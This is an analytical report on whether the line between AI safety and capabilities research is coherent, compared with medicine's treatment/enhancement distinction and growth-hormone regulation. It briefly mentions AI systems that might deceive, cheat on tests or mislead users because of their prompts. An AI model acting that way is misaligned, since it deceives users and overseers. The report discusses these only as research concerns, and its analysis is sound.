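# Is the Line Between AI Safety Research and AI Capabilities Research Coherent?

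## The two distinctions and the jobs they are given

People who fund, publish or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) research often sort it into two kinds. They call it safety research when the researchers present it as reducing the harm AI might do, and capabilities research when the researchers present it as making AI systems able to do more. Teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent would normally count as safety research, while getting better mathematics out of the same computing power would count as capabilities research. Plenty of work is harder to place, and Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, called the distinction "a fairly confused one" in *Defining alignment research* (2024).

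Medicine has a similar, older distinction between treating disease and enhancing healthy people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancements as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. Synthetic growth hormone is a standard example. A doctor who gives it to a child whose body makes too little is treating a deficiency, while a doctor who gives it to a short child with normal hormone levels is enhancing, even if both children gain the same few centimetres. The two debates have gone on largely without reference to each other, so the comparison is this report's own.

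### Some basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers a little at a time to bring the model's outputs closer to a target. Chatbot developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model is fluent but erratic, and bad at following instructions.

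Most developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of the model's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. The method suits goals that nobody can define formally. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives "helpful" as an example and describes RLHF as today's foundational alignment technique, used at all the leading laboratories. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) add that RLHF is practical because, on complicated language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.

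Capabilities are what an AI system can do, across many tasks. Examples in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make a series of decisions. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. A system can be highly capable but poorly aligned, or the reverse. Some authors use "alignment" for an activity instead of a property. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it in its glossary as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values.

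A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Evaluation is the broader practice of testing what a system can do and what it tends to do, using benchmarks as well as less standardised methods, such as having testers pose as malicious users. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network (the type of program behind today's chatbots) and how that produces its behaviour. Many researchers want it because watching a system's behaviour may not be enough, particularly if the system is capable of deception.

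### Where the lines came from

The medical line has several historical sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives most prominence to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to breed "better people" through reproductive controls and left a lasting suspicion of projects to improve human beings. Doping in sport, the commercial beauty industry and early attempts at human gene transfer each produced a further literature. From the start, much of the argument was about whether the authorities could identify enhancement technologies and put them under special oversight while leaving ordinary medicine alone. The works that established the current vocabulary date from the 1990s.

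The line between AI safety and capabilities research descends from an idea about technology in general. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on risks of human extinction or comparably permanent disaster, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get broken, and with something like a self-replicating machine, one violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He treated a development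 as neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless responsible countries did the work. *Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that he offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

In the original proposal, Bostrom sorted technologies and did not discuss sorting research projects. He also listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with the other risks.

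Later writers applied the idea to AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened it from technologies to ideas and called the result "differential intellectual progress", which means putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of the risk-increasing kind. *Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, argues for applying this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers need to know how to build AGI to make any kind, but to make a friendly one they also need to know how to make it friendly. Progress only on how to build AGI therefore brings the unfriendly kind closer. This is probably the simplest case for drawing a line between safety and capabilities research. It assumes that people will not learn how to make AGI friendly merely by learning how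 to build it, and anyone who doubts that has less reason to want the line.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to individual papers. They asked safety researchers to show that a method improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, and to watch for what may be called capability spillover, a gain in capabilities caused by safety research. Although they relied on the distinction between safety and capabilities, they warned that a "safety vs. capabilities" framing would be counterproductive. More intelligent models might avoid failures or might do damage more effectively, so the overall effect of capabilities on safety is mixed.

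Between 2002 and 2022, the things to be sorted shrank from whole technologies to individual papers. It is easy to say whether a vaccine or a weaponised virus should be developed faster. Papers are harder to sort, because two papers on how neural networks learn may share most of their content, and their uses may not be apparent for years.

### What each line is for

In medicine, the line between treatment and enhancement marks an upper limit on what the health professions do. A doctor who provides an enhancement has to justify it in a way that a doctor setting a broken leg does not, and patients have no claim, as patients, to receive one. On the usual view, a fair insurance plan may also exclude enhancements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how cosmetic surgeons respond by saying that they are relieving psychological suffering, and how insurers then ask to see the diagnosis.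 Research funders have used the same line to set priorities.

Calling a procedure an enhancement places it outside the scope of medicine, which is awkward because enhancements are by definition improvements and medicine exists to improve people's welfare. Defenders of the line between treatment and enhancement have usually answered by appealing to normal function, roughly the level at which a body part or process typically works in people of the same age and sex.

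No insurers back the AI line, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that no consensus has emerged on what makes a topic part of AI safety. The label still matters in practice. Grantmakers have funding programmes for AI safety, so a project's label can affect its budget. The label also affects whom governments consult, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries help determine who counts as an expert in it. Casper and Mindermann limit their agenda to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and they want investment in it to keep pace with investment in capabilities. Nobody can check whether that is happening without some way to tell the two apart. They also use the line to identify where rivals might cooperate. Companies and countries that compete over capabilities may be able to share some safety work without giving up much,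 as Boeing and Airbus do in aviation.

TW123, a pseudonymous contributor to the EA Forum, suggested that disputes over whether work is alignment or capabilities are often really about whether the person doing it is a good person for doing it or just works for a corporate laboratory. The line also affects what people publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, kept some of its theoretical work on agents secret because, according to Ngo, its staff thought the work could advance capabilities.

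Companies also have an interest in having their work called safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) says they often present advances in capabilities as progress on safety by reporting scores on safety tests that rise as models become more capable. It also describes "safety by association", where research passes for safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. The distinction also matters for proposals to slow AI down. A government that wanted to restrict capabilities research but not safety research would have to tell laboratories which experiments it meant, which is much more demanding than deciding which grant applications to read first.

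### Three questions about a line

People who say that one of these distinctions "doesn't hold up" may mean quite different things. It helps to ask:

- Can anyone state the line without contradiction?
- Can people use it to sort real cases?
- Does it matter, morally or practically, on which side a case falls?

A line is coherent, in the narrow sense used here, if it can be drawn without contradiction, though it may still be useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the issues in much the same way for medicine. It takes the logical distinction between treatment and enhancement to be clear, and says the dispute is over how to use that distinction and what moral weight it has.

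A distinction can be coherent even if its boundary is blurred. No exact minute separates day from night, and sensible people may disagree about which it is at dusk, but we can say without contradiction that noon is day and midnight is night. Similarly, doctors who diagnose growth hormone deficiency have to pick a cut-off, even though a child just above it differs very little from a child just below. The difficulty is in classifying cases, and it is greatest near the boundary.

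A distinction can also be coherent when its two sides overlap. A surgeon can strengthen a cyclist's ankle to repair an injury or to give a healthy rider an edge. Because so many procedures are like this, the encyclopedia concludes that there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancing uses, and that rules aimed at the technologies will miss their target. It adds that the two uses remain distinct and might deserve different ethical responses. RLHF is a similar case in AI. Its safety rationale is that raters who consistently reward harmless behaviour will push a model towards safer outputs, but *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that when developers use RLHF to make a freshly pretrained model more helpful, they also make it more usable. One can describe these two effects separately even though a single procedure produces both. In an odder case, the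 Singapore agenda lists AI capabilities for cybersecurity, of a kind that favours defenders, among its safety priorities, so the safety research there means making a system more capable.

Some cases fall on neither side. Ngo thinks that most machine learning research improves performance in narrow areas and is unlikely to generalise far, and he calls it "applications research". In other cases, nobody knows yet which side the research falls on. Ngo compares AI research with the work of early physicists, who studied the motions of the stars and ended up with laws that govern objects on earth. Knowing that the answer will be clear in twenty years is little help to a funder who has to decide this year. But not knowing where a case falls doesn't make the line contradictory.

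Suppose someone defines safety research as work that makes systems better at doing what their users intend, and adds that no safety research is capabilities research. People who use a chess program intend it to win, so work that makes it win more often is safety research by this definition. It is also capabilities research in the ordinary sense, which contradicts the added clause. This way of drawing the line is incoherent, but it is fairly easy to repair, either by letting the categories overlap or by defining safety research differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, count a project as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. One may object to that definition on several grounds, but it does not contradict itself. To show that the distinction itself is incoherent, a critic would have to show that every formulation that could serve the purposes people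 have for it fails.

Whether the line matters is a further question. Sorting papers by whether the first author's surname begins with a vowel is coherent and easy, but no grantmaker should care about the result. A distinction can also matter without having a sharp boundary. No exact quantity of alcohol turns a safe driver into a dangerous one, but legislators still set a limit because the difference between sober and drunk drivers matters so much.

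A line can also matter in practice without marking a difference between right and wrong. An insurer may refuse to pay for enhancements to keep premiums down, without thinking less of people who buy them with their own money. In AI, a charitable funder may turn down capabilities projects simply because other people already pay for them. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this point to answer researchers who say they must advance capabilities to study safety, replying that work on general capabilities is "obviously not neglected".

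## The argument over treatment and enhancement in medicine

### Disease as a shortfall in function

Anyone who distinguishes treating disease from enhancing health needs a definition of disease. Defenders of this distinction most often use the one the philosopher Christopher Boorse set out in papers from 1975 and 1977. Boorse wanted a definition that biologists could apply without first deciding what makes a human life go well. He viewed the body as a collection of parts and processes that each contribute to survival and reproduction. For instance, the heart pumps blood and the pituitary gland releases growth hormone.

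Whether a part works normally depends on how its contribution compares with what is typical in a reference class, which for humans means people of the same sex and about the same age. Disease is an internal state that brings some function below its typical level, and health is the absence of disease. The typical level is a range, so someone slightly below average isn't ill. Someone far above average isn't ill either. A woman whose kidneys are failing has a disease even if she feels well, while a man who is miserable about the shape of his nose doesn't have one as long as he can breathe through it.

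On this account, treatment prevents or removes a shortfall in function, and enhancement raises a function already in the normal range. Doctors can often measure whether a patient has reached that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as an advantage that the account gives health care a single goal, which doctors can use to weigh the benefits and burdens of very different interventions.

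So far this account is only biological, and the philosopher Keisha Ray notes in *Justice in health care* (2013) that Boorse did not think every abnormality calls for treatment. Some writers on disability, among them Anita Silvers, worry that defining disease as abnormal function makes every unusual body seem to need repair. Ray reports that Theodore Benditt, who holds a view close to Boorse's, replies that this worry arises only if people infer "must be fixed" from "abnormal", which they don't have to do.

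### Daniels's argument from opportunity

The political philosopher Norman Daniels supplied a moral premise in *Just Health Care* (1985). He wanted to know why health care should have a special claim on a society's resources when people want plenty of other things too. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every society offers a range of life plans that people with ordinary talents could pursue there. Daniels calls this the normal opportunity range, and it varies with the society's resources.
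2. A person's talents and skills open up a share of that range. Disease shrinks the share.
3. Justice requires fair equality of opportunity, a principle Daniels takes from John Rawls. A just society therefore won't leave people to lose opportunities to a disease that somebody could correct.
4. Health care protects people's shares by keeping their functioning normal or bringing it back to normal, and this gives it a claim that most other goods lack.

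Daniels limits what medicine owes people. McGee, in *Ethical Issues in Enhancement*, describes the aim as restoring people to the status of "normal competitors" and not "equal" ones. Ray illustrates this with megalencephaly, an abnormal enlargement of the brain that sometimes reduces intellectual ability. Under Daniels's early theory, health services must help as far as they can if the condition takes a patient's memory below the typical level, but they owe nothing further to a patient who is left with a fairly good memory, however much that patient would like an exceptional one.

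Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin also tie what insurers must cover to diagnosable conditions. McGee explains that they do so partly because of moral hazard, the tendency of people to behave differently when someone else will pay. Fire insurance, for example, does not cover arson by the policyholder, since that would reward people for burning down their houses. Daniels and Sabin think covering ordinary unhappiness would create a milder version of the same problem. Daniels imagines an actor who believes he would perform better if he were beautiful. Medicine might well benefit him, but other people are entitled to refuse to pay for an expensive taste. According to Juengst, in *Enhancement Uses of Medical Technology*, insurers and professional societies make many of their decisions on grounds close to this diagnosis-based standard.

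In *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000), Daniels distinguishes services meant to prevent, cure or relieve conditions "that we view as diseases or disabilities" from interventions that improve what we view as a normal function or feature of our species. He thinks people can draw this line reasonably clearly, but accepts that there are grey areas and hard cases, which is a more modest claim than his critics sometimes suppose. By writing "we view as", he gives up some of Boorse's ambition to keep values out of the definition.

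More importantly, Daniels denies that the line determines what a health service must provide. A service with limited money may have to refuse some treatments, and it may have a duty to provide some services that treat no disease. Ray reports Daniels's example of non-therapeutic abortion, which a service might provide to safeguard women's rights. Daniels also denies that the line separates permissible interventions from impermissible ones. Juengst similarly describes it as a boundary of "medical obligation, not the boundary of medical tolerance", which means that a surgeon may straighten a healthy nose but has no duty to.

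By 2000 Daniels had loosened the theory further. *From Chance to Choice*, which he wrote with Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, discusses genetic conditions that are not diseases but still keep people from the normal opportunity range. According to Ray, the four accept using health care resources on some of these conditions too. This makes the theory more humane, but it also raises the question of how much the theory still depends on the concept of disease.

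### One operation, two uses

Many drugs and operations can be used for either treatment or enhancement. Chaproniere (2023), in *Disability and Human Enhancement*, gives the example of two students who take the stimulant Ritalin, one to manage attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and the other to concentrate better while revising for exams. Ray gives a more drastic example, a professional sprinter called Jane. In one version, a car accident crushes Jane's legs, surgeons amputate them to save her life, and she learns to run again on prosthetics. In the other, her legs are healthy, but she has them amputated because she has read that advanced prosthetics might make her faster.

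Buchanan argues that treatment and enhancement remain distinct uses even when the same procedure can serve as either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia applies this argument to the cyclist's ankle. Jane's two operations are easy to tell apart, even if the surgeon makes exactly the same cuts. One can also think that the first is good medicine and the second a terrible idea.

 

The reply succeeds, but regulators must then control uses, which is harder. The encyclopedia's example is a drug that improves memory. Regulators would probably approve it only for patients with neurological disease, and healthy people worried about ageing would then get it off-label, for a purpose the regulator has not approved. This has already happened with growth hormone. According to The New Atlantis' *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man*, short but healthy children made up nearly half of all American patients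 on the hormone by 1996, seven years before the regulator approved that use.

To classify a use of a drug as treatment or enhancement, someone has to find out why the patient wants it, and patients and doctors may have reasons not to be fully truthful. The encyclopedia points out that the medical profession can also invent new diagnoses fairly easily. Buchanan can accept all this, since a distinction can exist even if people can get around it, but these problems make the distinction less useful to an insurer.

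### Vaccination

Vaccines are a problem for the view that medicine should aim no higher than typical function. A measles vaccine gives a healthy child far more resistance to measles than she would naturally have, which sounds like enhancement. Yet most people regard vaccination as ordinary medicine. Roberts (2014), in *Treating the Enhancement Debate*, takes it as a standard example of an enhancement that nobody minds and notes that some authorities make it compulsory.

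Daniels's definition mentions prevention, but as he words it, vaccination seems to count as both treatment and enhancement, since it prevents a disease and also improves a normal immune system. He needs to add that prevention takes priority.

Juengst says the most common solution is to classify an intervention by the problem it addresses instead of the level of function it produces. By this test, an intervention against a disease or disability is treatment, even if it leaves the patient with better than normal resistance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this would include a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage but exclude attempts to strengthen muscles that face no diagnosable risk. McGee reports another option, which is to make prevention a separate category that is appropriate for doctors but not therapeutic.

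Judging an intervention by the problem it addresses makes vaccines count as treatment, but it makes many other interventions count too. Roberts adapts an example from Buchanan about people who live in a radioactive area, such as the outskirts of Chernobyl. If doctors could raise these people's resistance to radiation far above anything a human body has had before, this would prevent cancer and so count as treatment, which seems right. But a drug that slowed ageing in healthy thirty-year-olds would also prevent a great deal of disease. A defender of this approach can accept that the drug is treatment too, but must then admit that "treatment" may include some of the most radical changes anyone has proposed making to human beings.

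### Where to cut a continuum

Most bodily functions vary by degree, and no point on a chart of kidney function marks where low normal ends and disease begins. Ray discusses the philosopher Peter Schwartz, who calls this the "line drawing problem" and thinks that accounts like Boorse's have not solved it. Such accounts define disease as function below the typical level but don't specify how far below.

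Schwartz's own solution is to consider both how common a level of function is in the reference class and how much harm it causes. Both are needed because a test of rarity alone would count any harmless trait as a disease if it were unusual enough, and a test of harm alone would include limits that nearly everyone shares.

This procedure is workable, but it may bring values back in, because someone has to decide which consequences are bad and how bad they must be. Boorse could restrict the list to effects on survival and reproduction, which would keep the definition biological, but many of the conditions people see a doctor for have little effect on either. It seems more reasonable to accept that biology limits where the line can go and that people then choose a place within those limits, which leaves the line largely intact but not value-free.

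Measurement adds a practical difficulty. Murano (2020) notes in *A Disability Bioethics Reading of the FDA and EMA Evaluations* that some children whom doctors classify as short for no known reason may have a subtle hormone deficiency that the tests miss. Two children may therefore receive different diagnoses because of test quality, even if everyone agrees on the definition.

### A baseline that moves

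Roberts points out that a normal life span a hundred years ago was very different from one in a rich country today. If what counts as normal depends on time and place, the same intervention can be an enhancement in one century and a treatment in the next. Vaccination is another example, because once most children have had the measles vaccine, immunity is typical for their age and an unvaccinated child falls below the norm.

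He also argues that a regress follows if "normal" means average and medicine should bring everyone up to it. Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 6 on some function, so the average is 3. Raising the first two to 3 increases the average to 4, which puts them below average again. Repeating the treatment pushes the other two towards 6, so the supposed limit on medicine becomes the level of the best performer.

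Boorse avoids this regress because he uses a typical range and doesn't count everyone below average as ill. But a cut-off that moves with the population causes a similar problem. The New Atlantis observes that if doctors made the shortest one per cent of children taller, other children would become the shortest one per cent. After several generations, heavy spending on hormones might have moved the whole distribution upwards and left as many relatively short people as before.

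The obvious remedy is to fix the reference population. Paediatric growth charts already do this by comparing a child with children measured in the past. A fixed chart stops the regress, although somebody must still choose which children to measure and when to update it. McGee reports a more general complaint, that any measure of species function depends on the investigator's values and the population they happened to study. That seems right, but people can have good or bad reasons for a convention. For example, a chart based on well-nourished children is a better guide to growth than one based on children in a famine.

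A further choice is whether to compare patients with other people or with their former selves. Roberts imagines a very fast runner who pulls a hamstring. Doctors who restore his speed would normally say they are treating an injury, even though they are taking him far above the human norm. McGee describes a piano tuner who injures his hand. His therapists consider him cured once the hand works as well as most people's, although he can no longer tune pianos and restoring his old skill would cost millions of dollars. The runner's doctors use a personal baseline and the tuner's therapists use a species-wide one. Either is consistent if people stick to it, but anyone who switches between them according to the price of the operation is no longer using normal function to decide.

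Age causes a similar difficulty. Boorse compares people with others of their own age, so a liver that is normal for a 90-year-old may still be fairly poor. Roberts asks why doctors repairing that liver should stop at what is normal for 90 if they could make it better. Daniels could best reply that they needn't stop, because he limits only what patients can claim, and a hospital that can do better cheaply is free to do so. The same reply applies when the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether designers should make powered wheelchairs stop at the distance where a walking person would tire. They clearly shouldn't, and nothing in Daniels's theory requires it.

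### Two short boys

The best-known challenge to the line between treatment and enhancement comes from a 1990 article in the *Journal of Pediatrics* by David Allen and Norman Fost. It concerns two 11-year-old boys, Johnny and Billy. Johnny has too little growth hormone because of a brain tumour, and his parents are of average height. Billy produces a normal amount, but his parents are extremely short. Without treatment, each boy will probably grow to about 160 centimetres (5 feet 3 inches). Later writers have changed the details, and in *The New Atlantis* the boys are nine-year-olds called Nate and Carl with a predicted height of 5 feet.

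On the usual view, Johnny has a disease and Billy does not, so giving Johnny the hormone is treatment and giving it to Billy is enhancement. Yet neither boy chose his height, other children will tease them both, and both may have the same trouble later with jobs and dating. If the reason for helping Johnny is that being very short will make his life harder, it applies equally to Billy. Roberts also doubts that giving Billy the hormone is enhancement, because 160 centimetres is unusually short for a man in a rich country today. Whether it counts as enhancement depends on whether one assesses the boys' hormone levels or their heights.

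The New Atlantis gives a physiological reply. Growth hormone does more than make children taller, and a deficiency can affect the kidneys, blood pressure and sexual maturation. Doctors who treat Johnny replace something his body lacks, whereas Billy would be getting hormone on top of a normal supply. This is a good reason to treat Johnny even if he doesn't mind being short, but it doesn't justify treating the boys' heights differently. If a drug affected only height, Johnny's kidneys would be irrelevant, and the two boys would have equally strong claims to it.

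Daniels's early theory puts Johnny first because Johnny has a disease. In the later version, as Ray reconstructs it, both boys have a claim if extreme shortness keeps people from the normal range of opportunities in their society, and otherwise neither does. Ray contrasts this with the view of Shlomi Segall, who asks whether a condition is disadvantageous, unwanted and something the person could not reasonably have avoided. Segall would treat the boys alike, and the distinction between treatment and enhancement would no longer matter.

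In *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2011), Nils Holtug criticises the theory in *From Chance to Choice* more directly. He argues that its model of equal opportunity contains "a troubling tension" and that neither rationale offered for the model justifies it. The case of the two boys shows why a defence based on opportunity is hard to complete. If opportunity is what matters, it is unclear why the cause of a lost opportunity should matter too, and a defender who holds that the cause matters in its own right needs a reason that does not come from opportunity.

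The best reply is probably that public rules need criteria people can check. A doctor can test for a hormone deficiency, though imperfectly. It is much harder to measure how far a child's height will limit his life, and a rule that compensated every unchosen disadvantage would soon have to cover plain faces and poor singing voices. On this view, Billy loses out under a reasonable rule. The reply does not depend on a moral difference between him and Johnny, and someone who accepts it should be willing to make exceptions when the disadvantage is severe and the evidence is good.

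### What the regulators did

The Pink Sheet's *Humatrope for short stature* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Eli Lilly's growth hormone, Humatrope, on July 25, 2003, for idiopathic short stature, which means unusual shortness with no known medical cause. The approval covered children more than 2.25 standard deviations below average height for their age and sex, or about the shortest one per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs Growth Hormone for Short Kids* puts the limit at a predicted adult height of 5 feet 3 inches for a boy and 4 feet 11 for a girl. Billy, whose predicted height was 5 feet 3, would have been right on the boundary.

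People disagreed about what the decision meant. The New Atlantis concluded that the FDA had in effect redefined shortness as a deficiency. FDA head of endocrinology David Orloff told reporters, "This is not cosmetic use." But FDA commissioner Mark McClellan denied that the agency had made any philosophical judgement about short stature. In The Pink Sheet's *Commissioner McClellan sizes up Humatrope* (2003), he describes the question as whether the product was safe and effective for its intended use of increasing height. If he was right, the FDA approved the drug without deciding whether Billy was ill.

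The European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused a similar application in 2007 for another company's version of the same hormone. Murano compares the two decisions. Both regulators considered a gain in adult height of about 7 centimetres. The American briefing document describes this gain as "clinically meaningful" and includes a fairness argument: since doctors could already give the hormone for other conditions to correct shortness, it would be unfair to exclude children who were just as short for no known reason. The EMA called the gain modest. Its experts described the children as healthy, worried about giving them long-term medical therapy for cosmetic reasons, and wanted evidence that the hormone improved their lives as well as their height.

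The line between treatment and enhancement only partly explains why the Europeans and the Americans disagreed. The EMA was also concerned about long-term risks such as tumours and diabetes, and some of its experts doubted the size of the height gain because the study that measured it had no control group. Neither side was unanimous. Eight of the ten American advisers supported approval, although only three were convinced that the extra height was clinically meaningful. Ten of the 24 European experts voted in favour. Still, the disagreement shows that describing a child as healthy can change how much evidence regulators want. Added height may be enough when a drug corrects a disease, but when the child is healthy, regulators may reasonably ask how being taller would help.

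American specialists later became more cautious. Murano reports that the Pediatric Endocrine Society recommended against routine use of the hormone in children with idiopathic short stature, after many children who did not fit any approved category had sought treatment. Allen returned to the subject in *Growth Promotion Ethics and the Challenge to Resist Cosmetic Endocrinology* (2017), which called for guidelines that advise against treating the vast majority of short children. Idiopathic short stature remains an approved use of the hormone, and Lilly still lists it among the uses of Humatrope, but the company will stop distributing the drug on December 31, 2026.

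### Welfare instead of normality

Some philosophers set normal function aside and ask what makes people's lives better. In *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), John Harris argues that we cure disease to prevent harm or provide a benefit, and that the same reason supports improving healthy people. A vulnerability to cancer that everyone shares is normal, but it is no less bad for the people who get the cancer.

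Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane build this idea into the definition of enhancement. On their welfarist account, set out with Anders Sandberg in 2011, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in the relevant circumstances. Curing a disease is usually an enhancement in this sense. Circumstances matter because a change that helps one person may harm another. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but make a commercial airline pilot more likely to err. On the welfarist account, the same change could therefore be an enhancement for the first pilot and not for the second.

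Roberts reaches a similar conclusion using the example of Prozac. He supposes that the drug would make people with low self-esteem feel better even if they aren't depressed. To call this treatment, doctors would have to classify low self-esteem as a disorder. Roberts thinks it simpler to admit that helping people feel better is worthwhile. In his view, the fact that a level of function is common in a species has no moral significance, and to suppose otherwise is to derive an "ought" from an "is". He would abandon the distinction and ask directly whether an intervention promotes well-being, respects people's rights over their bodies and is fair to others.

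His argument works better against people who think enhancement is wrong in itself than against Daniels. Daniels derives his "ought" from the principle of fair equality of opportunity, not from the fact that some level of function is typical. Normal function matters in his account as a means of protecting opportunity. A critic could reject the opportunity principle, but would need a different argument.

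David Resnik's criticism has a similar limitation. In *The Moral Significance of the Therapy-Enhancement Distinction in Human Genetics* (2000), he argues that the distinction marks no firm boundary between moral and immoral genetic interventions. He holds that some therapies are unacceptable and some enhancements are fine, so people have to judge each case by the facts and their moral principles. Daniels, whose paper appeared in the same journal issue, is on the other side of the debate, but he also denied that the line separates the permissible from the impermissible.

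The welfarist definition is compatible with the older distinction, too. Someone can agree that curing pneumonia and improving a healthy memory both make life better, and still point out that only the first repairs something. Welfarists deny that this difference matters in itself. Daniels's best reply is again about what people can demand from each other. Welfare may be the right consideration for individuals spending their own money, but a public insurer that promised to pay for whatever improved its members' lives would have no obvious place to stop. It would also have to judge how much each life would improve. Normal function is a cruder standard and will sometimes give the wrong answer about a particular patient, but it is easier to apply.

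### Coherence, sorting and moral weight

None of these objections shows that every version of the line between treatment and enhancement is incoherent. The regress about averages comes closest, because medicine that aims at the average moves the average each time it succeeds, but using the typical range of a fixed population avoids the problem. People who say that medicine must never raise function above the typical level contradict themselves if they also accept vaccines as proper medicine, but they can give up the first claim and keep a line based on preventing disease.

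The continuum and the choice of baseline mainly make it hard to sort cases into treatment and enhancement. People have to settle some cases by choosing where to draw the line, and different choices would put Barry the runner or a 90-year-old's liver on different sides of it. Dual use also makes sorting harder, because regulators have to consider the patient and the diagnosis as well as the drug.

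The example of the two boys and the welfarist argument both concern the moral weight of the distinction between treatment and enhancement, and both require that we can at least sometimes tell the two apart. To object that Johnny and Billy fall on opposite sides of the line, we must know which side each is on. This is a problem for Roberts, who argues both that the distinction is unclear and that it does not match what is permissible. His evidence for the second claim is that vaccination is plainly an enhancement and plainly acceptable, but he could not know it was an enhancement if the distinction were as unclear as he says.

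## Which medical arguments carry over to AI research

Each of the six objections to the line between treatment and enhancement has a counterpart in AI research.

| Objection in medicine | Counterpart in AI research |
|---|---|
| The same operation can treat or enhance. | The same training method can make a model refuse dangerous requests or make it better at whatever its users want. |
| Vaccination is ordinary medicine, yet it raises resistance above the normal level. | Some work prevents harm by making a model better at something, such as finding security holes before attackers do. |
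| Bodily functions vary by degree, and no point on the scale marks where disease begins. | Projects vary by degree in how much they add to capabilities, and no amount of capability spillover marks where safety research ends. |
| What counts as normal changes with time and population. | Models improve so fast that an advance soon becomes the least that people expect. |
| Two boys are equally short, but only one has a disease. | Two models give equally harmful answers, one from ignorance and one because something pushes it to mislead. Curing the ignorance sounds like capabilities research, although users suffer the same harm. |
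| What matters is whether an intervention makes life better, whatever its label. | What matters is how much a project reduces harm, whatever its label. |

*M-CARE* (2026), a proposal to write up AI misbehaviour as clinical case reports, describes two models whose situation is much like Johnny and Billy's. Both models "hallucinate", meaning that they state falsehoods as fact. One does so because its training data contains errors, and the other because its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) pushes it to answer even when it is unsure. The proposal classes these as different conditions that need different treatments. The cause may therefore matter more for the models than it did for the boys, since the same hormone would make either boy taller.

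A joint project of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the AI company Anthropic resembles vaccination. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks for reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can practically settle. In the main one, models rate arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and score well if their ratings match those of experts. The researchers hope that measuring this skill will help people improve it selectively, so that AI can help work out how to govern and align AI. If this works, it will reduce risk by making models more capable.

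The closest match to the welfare objection is Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that people should judge efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits. But they object to a division within safety research, between work on catastrophes and work on social harms such as bias. They still draw a boundary around the field, with research on using AI to help people flourish outside it. That boundary between preventing harm and doing good looks rather like the one Daniels defends in medicine.

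### Uses and research projects

Ngo thinks that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful mainly for describing AI systems, and that applying them to research causes problems. A tester can measure how many hard problems a model solves and, separately, how often it cheats when it has the chance. Both results describe one model at one time, but nobody can run a comparable test on a research project.

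Bioethicists similarly argue that there are no enhancement technologies, only enhancing uses. This preserves the medical distinction because a use is a single event. When a surgeon operates on the cyclist's ankle, the ankle is already either injured or sound, and the surgeon has a reason for operating. A research project, however, produces knowledge that many people may use for purposes they haven't yet thought of, so anyone who wants to classify it by its effects has to add up all those uses in advance.

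One can still tell the uses of an AI method apart. A contributor to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, describes scripting an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent consider whether the action is ethical, whether it will work or what it will cost. The contributor expects the method to improve capabilities if developers use it for that purpose, but not if they use it strictly for alignment. However, a researcher who publishes the method releases it for all of these uses.

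Something like this happened with the instruction "let's think step by step". *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong post, points out that it looked like a harmless way to get a model to reflect more deeply, perhaps on messy philosophical questions. It turned out to work on many other problems too and encouraged the training methods behind today's reasoning models, which nobody could have predicted from its wording.

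Sorting by type of technique doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research either. *Model Medicine* (2026) groups remedies for faulty models by the part of the system they change. "Shell therapy" alters a model's operating environment, for example, while "targeted core therapy" edits particular numbers inside the model. This grouping may help an engineer decide where to intervene, but either kind of change could make a model safer or simply more useful.

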